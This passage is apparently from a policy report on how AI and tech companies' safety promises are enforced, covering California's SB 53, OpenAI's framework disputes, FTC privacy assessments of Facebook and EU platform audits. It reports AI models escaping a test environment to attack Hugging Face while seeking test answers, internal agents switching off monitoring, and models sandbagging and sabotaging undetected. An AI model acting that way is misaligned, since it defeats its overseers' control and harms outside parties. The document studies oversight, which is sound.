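| A summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| A report on any critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

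Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from the public documents, but they generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The confidential reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary of incidents that doesn't name the companies.

A company also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no such exemption for breaking the framework itself, so a company that honestly misread its own rules could still face a penalty.

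Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced that limit from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and dropped a requirement to publish assessments of internal use. An earlier version of the bill that the California State Assembly analyzed would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not. Unless the attorney general investigates, the state has to rely on what companies report and on employees who come forward. The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general.

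The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, brought two of the three complaints against OpenAI. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thinks the law demands very little, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument for this design, which is that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best technical standards. But because companies can be fined for breaking their commitments, they also have a reason to make those commitments vague.

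### GPT-5.3-Codex and three disputed words

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for its newest programming model. A system card is the document an AI company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI treated this model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

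A High rating requires several protections, including safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model heavily inside the company. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards.

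OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it could give the impression that every model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant that the safeguards were necessary only when such capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, and told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

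The dispute depends on whether the framework required internal safeguards. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but it acknowledged in the card that this monitoring ran after the fact and could not prevent harm the way adequate internal safeguards would. If the framework did require those safeguards, OpenAI's own description is strong evidence that the company didn't have them.

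Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, along with the judgment of its experts. The card contains evidence for both sides:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of work on difficult security tasks. OpenAI itself wrote that its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
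- Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to cyber capability and autonomy. It had no definitive proof that the model's cyber capability was High, but rated it High because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it concluded from the lack of evidence that the safeguards weren't required. If it had applied the cyber standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards, since it is hard to rule out an ability without a robust test for it.

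Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That criticism holds even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because outsiders cannot object in time to a clarification that first appears with the model.

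Outsiders already had the framework and the card, but nobody with authority had interpreted them, and more test results would not settle what the rule meant. A court could interpret them if the attorney general sued. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public cannot tell whether the state rejected the complaint, is still looking into it or never took it up.

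### Had an internal model reached "Critical"?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. They appear to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them.

The Preparedness Framework's higher danger level is "Critical". If a model reaches it, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. A model can meet the definition of Critical in either of two ways. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the attack met the definition.

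| Part of the definition | Public evidence from the attack |
|---|---|
| **First way:** finds and exploits unknown flaws without human help | The models did this at least once. |
| The flaws are "of all severity levels" | Unclear. Johnston noted that the models may not have used the most severe kind, such as one giving control of a computer's operating system. |
| The flaws are in many well-defended, real-world systems | The attack involved OpenAI's own test environment and one outside company. |
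| **Second way:** plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal | Plausible, but it depends on how new the methods were and how well Hugging Face had defended itself. |

The attack was therefore good evidence, but not proof, that at least one model was close to Critical. When Fortune asked whether the models had met the standard, OpenAI didn't answer directly. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

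OpenAI's later statements imply that it did not think either model in the July attack had reached Critical. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for another model, GPT-6 Astra, but that Astra had played no part in the attack. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI called Astra its first model to reach Critical.

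Outsiders can't check that judgment because they have never been able to test the unreleased model. An auditor would need its test results from before and after the attack, the logs of the attack, and records of who decided on the rating and when. The same records could show whether OpenAI kept its promise about Astra. OpenAI wrote that it paused work that did not comply with its new safeguards, which is narrower than a promise to halt development. It released Astra 27 days after saying that a Critical rating was possible.

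The attack also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were, now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. This complaint is stronger than the one about the Critical rating because it is based on OpenAI's own reading of the framework. OpenAI could reply that it didn't know how autonomous the models were until the attack. By September, OpenAI accepted in Astra's card that the combination of cyber capability and autonomy required safeguards "even for internal deployment".

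It is less clear whether SB 53 covers the promise to halt development. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework that California's law requires. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but the explicit promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan described in July as voluntary. Breaking that promise might not count as breaking the framework that SB 53 requires. Misleading the public about the promise could still violate the law, which bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

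### The missing risk tiers

The September dispute was about OpenAI's new framework, which lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of these, the framework defines three tiers of increasing danger. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53.

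OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

Anyone can check whether the tiers are missing by reading the system cards. OpenAI could refute the complaint by pointing to a page that lists them, but its reply to Fortune cited no such page. The change log in Astra's card shows no tiers added through 29 September.

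It is harder to say whether OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers. The framework's wording is looser than Fortune's description of it as a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promised to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", but did not specify that the details would include the tier. For harmful manipulation, it defined no tiers and called its approach exploratory.

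Outsiders can see that the tiers are missing, but they can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them privately or never assigned any. If it assigned them and kept them private, it may have left out results that SB 53 requires companies to summarize when they release a model. If it never assigned any, it has to explain why doing so was not appropriate or practicable.

For cyberattacks, the omission makes little practical difference. The Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical closely match those of Tiers 2 and 3, so a reader can infer that Astra belongs in Tier 3. The omission matters more for loss of control, which has no equivalent rating in the Preparedness Framework, according to the Midas Project. Under the new framework, a Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers.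 In Tier 3, monitoring can't reliably determine whether the model is evading human control.

Astra's card includes findings directly relevant to these definitions. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security limits in ordinary use. The company deserves credit for disclosing worrying evidence, but it didn't say how that evidence compares with its own scale, so readers can't tell whether it considers "sometimes" reliable enough for Tier 2.

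Even if the Midas Project is right, the penalty would be small. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If each release counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, or about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites. Counting the three categories with tiers separately would raise the limit to $9 million.

### Complaints about Google and xAI

The Midas Project has made similar complaints about other companies. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a programming model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher. Outsiders could compare this score with the rule because xAI had chosen a numerical threshold and a public test. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, so there was still a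 dispute about which models the rule covered.

Google's case concerned which model Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, was running on. Google updated Deep Think on 12 February 2026, and it then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project then suspected that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

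The timing is suggestive, but a better way of using the old model could also raise its score. A public log like Apple's could show which model users had reached.

### The release OpenAI held back

Companies also sometimes report that they stopped a release because of their safety rules. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

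If the account is accurate, OpenAI did what its Frontier Governance Framework promises when a model's risks are unacceptable, and gave up a planned release to do so. But outsiders could confirm very little of this. They could see that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but not how GPT-6.1 had scored, whether OpenAI had set the pass mark before the tests, or whether cost or disappointing performance had also contributed to the decision.

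SB 53 provides little help here because it requires a public report only when a company deploys a model. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 internally, it might send a summary of the risks to the Office of Emergency Services, but the public could not read it. A company that releases a questionable model therefore has to publish more about it than one that holds the model back. The law does give some reason to trust Jain's explanation, since a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk could lead to a penalty.

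OpenAI could make the decision much easier to check by publishing the tests, the pass mark, the date the pass mark was set, and the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. Outside testers with access to both models could then repeat a sample of the tests. If GPT-6.2 passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, that would be good evidence that the standard had affected what OpenAI released, although OpenAI might also have trained GPT-6.2 to do well on those tests.

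### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The lawsuit is not a penalty case under SB 53, though a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

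Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Outsiders could not have tested OpenAI's assurance beforehand because the experiments took place inside the company.

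According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Outsiders could not have found the higher figure. If the two counts use the same definition, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September.

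OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. These steps may well make future experiments safer, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

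The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 400 times as much, but the lawsuit could cost OpenAI far more than that if the court counted violations by the number of people misled. The court orders may matter more than the money, since SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework.

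SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack to the state. No deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses have come to light. Without such harm, the attack would count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception would not count. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted the state to strengthen it.

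A later disclosure seems closer to the definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, as Bonta pointed out in the lawsuit. The public has no right to see any report OpenAI may have sent the Office of Emergency Services on either incident.

By early December, California did not appear to have publicly sued anyone for penalties under SB 53 itself. Private groups can't sue under that law, but some are trying the same route as the state. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organizations seek court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. One of the four is the Heat Initiative, which supported the 2026 audit of social media apps.

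Bonta's lawsuit could still help resolve the July dispute. If the case goes to trial, the state could demand OpenAI's test results for the unreleased model and question the people who rated it. A settlement might leave those records confidential.

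## Outside assessments required by law: Facebook's privacy order and the EU's platform audits

Unlike SB 53, two other legal regimes require companies to hire outside auditors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required Facebook to obtain independent assessments of its privacy program since 2012. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of every very large online platform. The Facebook assessments have the longer record, but they began badly. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period in which the company's executives learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misappropriated users' data.

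### How the FTC makes a promise binding

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Gray (2018) points out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* that the FTC does not require companies to have privacy policies. But if a company breaks a promise about privacy or safety, the agency can treat the promise as deceptive.

A first offense may cost the company little. In a reply to someone who wanted Facebook fined, the FTC (2012) explained that it could not seek civil penalties for a violation of Section 5 itself, only for a later violation of the order that settled the case. According to Gray, the Justice Department normally brings such penalty cases, and in 2018 the maximum was $41,484 per violation. If a company keeps disobeying an order, each day can count as a separate violation.

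The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, a later document in the Facebook case, summarizes the original charges that the company had broken promises to its users. According to those charges, Facebook told users that they could limit who saw their information but still shared it with outside app developers. It also said that photos and videos would be inaccessible once a user deleted an account, but they remained accessible.

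Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) forbids the company from misrepresenting how it protects users' information. It also requires Facebook to keep every widely distributed statement about privacy, along with the material it relied on for each one, for three years, and any document that calls its compliance into question for five years. An outsider checking an announced protection would want these records, but only the FTC can demand them.

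The order also required a "comprehensive privacy program" and independent assessments of it, the first after 180 days and then one every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. The assessor had to certify that the privacy controls worked well enough to provide "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC, but it could keep the later ones until the agency asked for them.

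### What PwC examined

Facebook chose PwC as its outside assessor. In a letter to the FTC about the assessment for 2013 to 2015, Facebook (2015) wrote that nine assertions defined its privacy program and that 61 controls supported them. An assertion is a statement by management about what the program achieves, and a control is a procedure meant to make that statement true, such as background checks and training for new employees.

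PwC's next report, covering 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, concluded that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to the Daily Herald's *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy*. PwC's earlier reports were similarly favorable.

Facebook's executives learned of Cambridge Analytica's conduct in December 2015, ten months into that period. The consultancy had improperly obtained information about 87 million users. Facebook did not tell those users at the time, and CBS News could not determine from the public report whether Facebook had told PwC. PwC may not have known, may have considered the matter outside its scope, or may have discussed it in a passage that the public can't read.

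### Why the controls could pass

The wording of PwC's opinion explains part of the result. According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), PwC based its conclusion on the privacy program "set forth in Management's Assertion". In this kind of examination, called an attestation engagement, the company's management selects the criteria and the assessor reports whether the company met them. (It has nothing to do with the cryptographic attestation that Apple's servers use.)

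Gray argues that the method can become circular, because the assessor certifies the program on the basis of management's own assertion that it is reasonable. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar.

The order made this possible by requiring the assessor to use procedures "generally accepted in the profession" without specifying which privacy standard to apply. The accounting profession had a detailed one, the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles. Facebook said it had used them as a benchmark, but Gray found that the company's checklist bore no resemblance to them. The order also required an explanation of why the controls suited a company of Facebook's size and complexity. PwC answered largely by repeating the order's wording and adding that management had developed the criteria with those factors in mind.

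PwC told Facebook in 2017 that it had tested the controls, and Gray was working from heavily redacted reports, so it would be unfair to conclude that PwC simply took Facebook's word. But Gray notes that "testing" can have a weak meaning in auditing and can include asking employees whether a procedure exists.

Even thorough tests might not have helped. Suppose one control requires staff to review each new feature for privacy risks. An assessor could pick 40 features at random, find a completed review for every one, and correctly report that the control works. If the review form has no question about what outside developers do with the data they receive, staff could miss the same danger in all 40 reviews. To find it, the assessor would have to ask which risks have no control and trace where users' information goes. Gray saw no sign in the public reports that anyone had mapped those flows.

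Gray also found no sign that the assessors had listed the promises companies made outside their official privacy policies, such as those in videos and executives' statements. Assessors could therefore approve a privacy program without checking whether the company had introduced a protection it announced.

The assessments were also limited in which companies they covered. The 2012 order defined Facebook to include its subsidiaries for the ban on misrepresentation, but not for the privacy program or the assessments. PwC therefore left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. The FTC asked about acquired companies in June 2015 and June 2017. PwC addressed its 2015 answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded the answer to the FTC.

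Outsiders could not judge the assessors' work. The public version of the 2017 report has 54 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Daily Herald could not tell whether the assessors had seen Facebook's source code or algorithms.

PwC's favorable opinion settled little, even for the FTC, which had required the assessment. In a complaint filed in July 2019, the government alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program and had done too little about the risks from outside developers. Facebook settled again without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether PwC or the government was right.

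Google's assessments had a similar weakness. PwC's first report on Google covered a period when, according to the FTC, Google was misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Google later paid more than $22 million over this. Gray found no mention of the case in the public version of the report.

### What the new order changed

The second settlement cost Facebook $5 billion, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. The company agreed to it in July 2019, and a court approved it in April 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) rewrote the rules for assessments.

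| Subject | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chooses and the FTC approves | Facebook still chooses, but independent directors and the FTC must both approve |
| Main task | Certify that the controls work | Judge each part of the program and identify gaps or weaknesses |
| Management's statements | No explicit limit | No finding may rely primarily on them |
| Evidence | No duty to list it in the report | The assessor lists the documents, tests and interviews and explains why they are sufficient |
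| Delivery to the FTC | Automatic only for the first report | Automatic for every report, within ten days of completion |

The order also extended the privacy program and the assessments to WhatsApp. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, which would cover an incident like Cambridge Analytica. If the company confirms that an outside developer has misused the information of at least 500 users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.

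These rules address most of the weaknesses in the earlier reports, but the biggest remaining one is that Facebook hires the firm that assesses it. The independent directors meet the assessor every quarter without management present and must approve any decision to dismiss it. That should make honest criticism less risky for the assessor, though a firm that wants more work from technology companies may still prefer not to upset one.

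### What the next assessor found

The first assessment under the new rules was much more critical. Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti, which examined the six months to April 2021. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) describes a 230-page report. Protiviti called the new program "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but found it needed "substantial additional work".

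The stricter rules probably contributed to the difference, since they required Protiviti to look for gaps and PwC's instructions had not. However, the assessor had also changed, and Protiviti was examining a program only months old, which would likely have more gaps than an established one under any rules.

The public still can't see what most of the gaps were. The redactions hide even how many documents Protiviti reviewed and how many people it interviewed. Protiviti said it had tested whether outside apps could get more data than they were supposed to, the problem at the center of the Cambridge Analytica affair, but its description of that test is redacted too. Meta, formerly Facebook, told Swift that the FTC had decided on the redactions, with input from Meta and Protiviti, to protect confidential commercial information.

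That is a fair reason to withhold details of Meta's systems, but hardly one to withhold the number of interviews. The 2020 order required the assessor to explain its evidence to the FTC but gave no one else a right to read the explanation.

### Two announced protections that failed

In 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings to argue for tougher restrictions on Meta. It also alleged that two announced protections had not worked as described.

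In April 2018, shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Facebook announced that apps would lose access to a user's data if the user had not opened them for 90 days. The FTC alleges that some apps continued to receive new information until June 2020. An outsider with an app could have tested this by connecting a test account, leaving it unused for 91 days and requesting its data. But the failure occurred only "in some instances", so one test in which Facebook withheld the data would not have ruled it out.

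The other protection was for children. Facebook launched Messenger Kids, a chat app for under-13s, in December 2017 and told parents that children could communicate only with contacts the parents had approved. The FTC describes three coding errors that broke this promise:

- From June 2018 to July 2019, a child using an Android device could start a group text chat without the app checking whether the other members were approved to talk to one another.
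- From November 2018 to January 2019, users of the ordinary Messenger app could add unapproved people to a video call with a child.
- From May to July 2019, another error again let some Messenger users add people to such calls.

A tester could have found the first error with three children's test accounts and a few parents' accounts. Child A would be allowed to talk to B and C, but B and C would not be allowed to talk to each other. If A started a group chat with both, the app should have blocked it. Testing only one-to-one messages would have missed the error.

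The FTC lists these failures separately from Protiviti's findings, and all three errors in Messenger Kids predate the period Protiviti examined, so the failures show what an assessor should test, not what Protiviti missed. In each case, Facebook had made a specific public promise that an assessor could have checked.

### Meta's response and the fight over the order

Meta rejects the FTC's account. In an 847-page filing, Meta (2024) argued that it had "more than satisfied" every requirement for the privacy program. In the filing's headings, Meta states that it addressed all the findings from 2021 and that the 2023 assessment supports its position. Much of the argument under them is redacted, so the public can't check whether the 2023 assessment found fewer or less serious problems.

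The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. Unlike the existing order, this would give the assessor's findings an immediate consequence. It would also put the assessor under great pressure, because one unresolved gap could delay every launch at the company that hired it.

More than three years later, the FTC had been unable to impose the change. Meta argued that only a federal court could revise the settlement. Judge Timothy Kelly first ruled that he had no jurisdiction over Meta's agreement with the FTC, but an appeals court disagreed (MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). In April 2026 the government asked the court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceedings (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop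 reopening* (2026)). In November, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court had exclusive jurisdiction (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

Meanwhile, in September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the false statements concerned Facebook's outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so a company can mislead people about its checks as well as its protections. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, five times the FTC settlement (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026)).

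### Yearly audits in the EU

The FTC's assessments apply to companies that the agency has already accused of wrongdoing. The Digital Services Act's audits cover every online platform or search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large, even if no one has shown that the company broke a promise. That designation generally requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

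Article 37 of the act requires an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the company meets the act's obligations, including those to assess and reduce serious risks to society, and any commitments it has made under the act's codes of conduct. The audit can therefore cover voluntary promises made in those codes, but it leaves out promises made only in a press release unless they bear on one of the act's obligations.

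The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor also recommends specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe what it will do instead.

As in Facebook's case, the company chooses and pays the auditor. The act bars firms that have recently provided the company with other services related to the subject of the audit, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years, and bans fees that depend on the result. But no regulator has to approve the choice, whereas the FTC must approve Meta's. The public sees more than in the US, because the company must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential information.

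A safety obligation shows how much depends on the auditor's method. Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security. Suppose a platform says it meets this obligation partly by stopping adults from messaging teenagers who don't follow them. An auditor could test that claim in several ways:

| What the auditor does | What a good result would show |
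|---|---|
| Reads the policy and interviews the staff responsible | The company intends to block such messages |
| Inspects the code and the record of changes to it | The company built the block, and the code appears to do what the policy says |
| Sends messages from adult test accounts to teen ones | The block works in the situations tested |
| Searches a large sample of real message records for violations | The block works for nearly all users |

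All four tests could support a positive opinion, but the first would have missed the failure of Instagram's own block in March 2025. Readers need to know which tests the auditor carried out. The grades proposed for AI audits would make this clearer, because they show how much a conclusion relies on the company's own statements.

Article 28 is worded generally, so someone has to decide which measures are "appropriate and proportionate" before an auditor can test for them. If the auditor adopts the platform's own definition, the audit has the same weakness as PwC's opinion on Facebook.

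### Researchers' access to platform data

The Digital Services Act also gives researchers a way to study platforms without relying on the auditor. Under Article 40, very large platforms must give eligible researchers access to data that is already public, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. Researchers who pass a vetting procedure can also request non-public data to study serious risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them. A national regulator, rather than the company, decides whether the request is justified.

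Researchers could use non-public data to estimate, for example, how many teenagers receive messages from adult strangers and whether that number fell after a platform started blocking such messages. The detailed rules for requests for such data took effect only on 29 October 2025.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, including a failure to meet its duty to share public data with researchers. The Commission found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and that X's process for granting access put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two breaches involved the blue checkmarks that X sold as a sign of verification and the poor quality of its public archive of advertisements.

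The decision shows that the Commission will enforce researchers' access. It is weaker evidence that the audits are useful, because the Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, before the first audits under the act were due.

### Paperwork or real change

Critics argue that compulsory assessments reward companies for documenting procedures. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, told Swift that Facebook had not fundamentally changed its business of collecting data about people. Protiviti's praise partly fits the criticism about documentation, since it said Facebook had redesigned its "compliance documentation", among other things.

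But the 2020 order also required changes that went beyond documents. Facebook had to review every new or modified product for privacy risks before launch, and it could no longer target advertisements using phone numbers that people had provided for account security. Protiviti concluded that the company had "in effect, created a new Privacy Program". Those changes were mainly due to the order itself. The assessor found what Facebook had left unfinished and gave the FTC evidence for demanding more.

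Weak evidence also suggests that the earlier assessments had some effect. Facebook introduced a new control for the risks from acquired companies in 2015, the same year the FTC first asked whether PwC had examined them. The timing suggests that the FTC's questions prompted the change, though Facebook may have planned it already. If the questions did prompt it, the assessments helped because the FTC read the report and asked what it had left out.

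The FTC can also challenge an assessment that is too narrow. In 2017 it accused Upromise, a college savings service, of breaking an earlier order partly by submitting assessments with an "impermissibly narrow" scope, according to Gray. The FTC brought no similar case over PwC's clean reports on Facebook.

The best public evidence of an assessment's effect would be a list of the gaps it found, with the date the company fixed each one and the result of a second test. The EU's published responses to audits provide part of this, because they commit a company to specific measures that the next auditor can check. Any such list for Facebook is redacted.

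### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now using its power to act against deceptive claims to examine AI companies. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The investigation had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

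By early December the FTC did not appear to have publicly accused either company of breaking the law. A subpoena demands information and does not mean the agency has reached a conclusion. If the FTC found that a company had misled the public about its safeguards, the first case might end as Facebook's did in 2012, with no fine but an order lasting many years. How much protection the order offered would depend heavily on whether the FTC took its assessment rules from Facebook's 2012 order or its 2020 order.

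## What a reporting requirement would have to contain

The FTC's 2020 order requires Facebook's assessor to explain its evidence, but companies rarely say in advance what evidence would show that a new protection works. Many disputes over announced protections are therefore about what the company promised. A law could require companies to settle this by filing a short public form on the day of the announcement.

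The form would need eight items, each prompted by something that has already gone wrong. The entries below are an invented rewrite of OpenAI's promise to contact parents if a teenager shows "signs of acute distress".

| Item | Example entry | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dated claim | 1 March 2027: ChatGPT alerts a linked parent when a teenager describes a current risk of suicide or self-harm. | OpenAI used "redirect" for its homework reminders in a launch post and "may suggest" on a help page. |
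| Who is covered | All US users aged 13 to 17 with a linked parent account | Meta described Nudity Protection as "rolling out globally" but warned elsewhere that some readers might not have it. |
| Qualifying conditions | The accounts have been linked for at least three hours, and the parent has not switched alerts off. | Parents could learn of the three-hour wait only after outsiders had tested the alerts. |
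| Pass mark | The alert arrives within 60 minutes in at least 95% of 300 test conversations that experts agreed in advance warrant one. | YouTube claimed it would remove twice as many predatory comments but gave no baseline. |
| Delivery date | 1 April 2027, for everyone covered | OpenAI announced eating-disorder alerts without a date, and they went live 23 days later. |
| Later changes | The old and new wording of each change, its date, and whether it strengthens or weakens the promise | AI companies left most changes to their safety frameworks at least partly unexplained. |
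| Results report | Every six months: the number of tests, alerts and delays, with matching figures from real use | Meta claimed that Teen Accounts reduce unwanted contact but gave no figures. |
| Penalty | A signed statement that the filing is true, with a fine if the company knew it was false | The FTC could not fine Facebook for the broken promises that led to the 2012 order. |

The company would choose its own numbers. If it had not decided on a date or a pass mark, it could write "none", and readers would know that the announcement was only a plan.

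The same form would work for other kinds of promises. OpenAI would have had to enter its pledge of computing power as a number of chip-hours for each year. A company that promises to pause training would have to name the test result that triggers the pause and the person or body that decides whether a model has reached it.

### Separating conditions from performance

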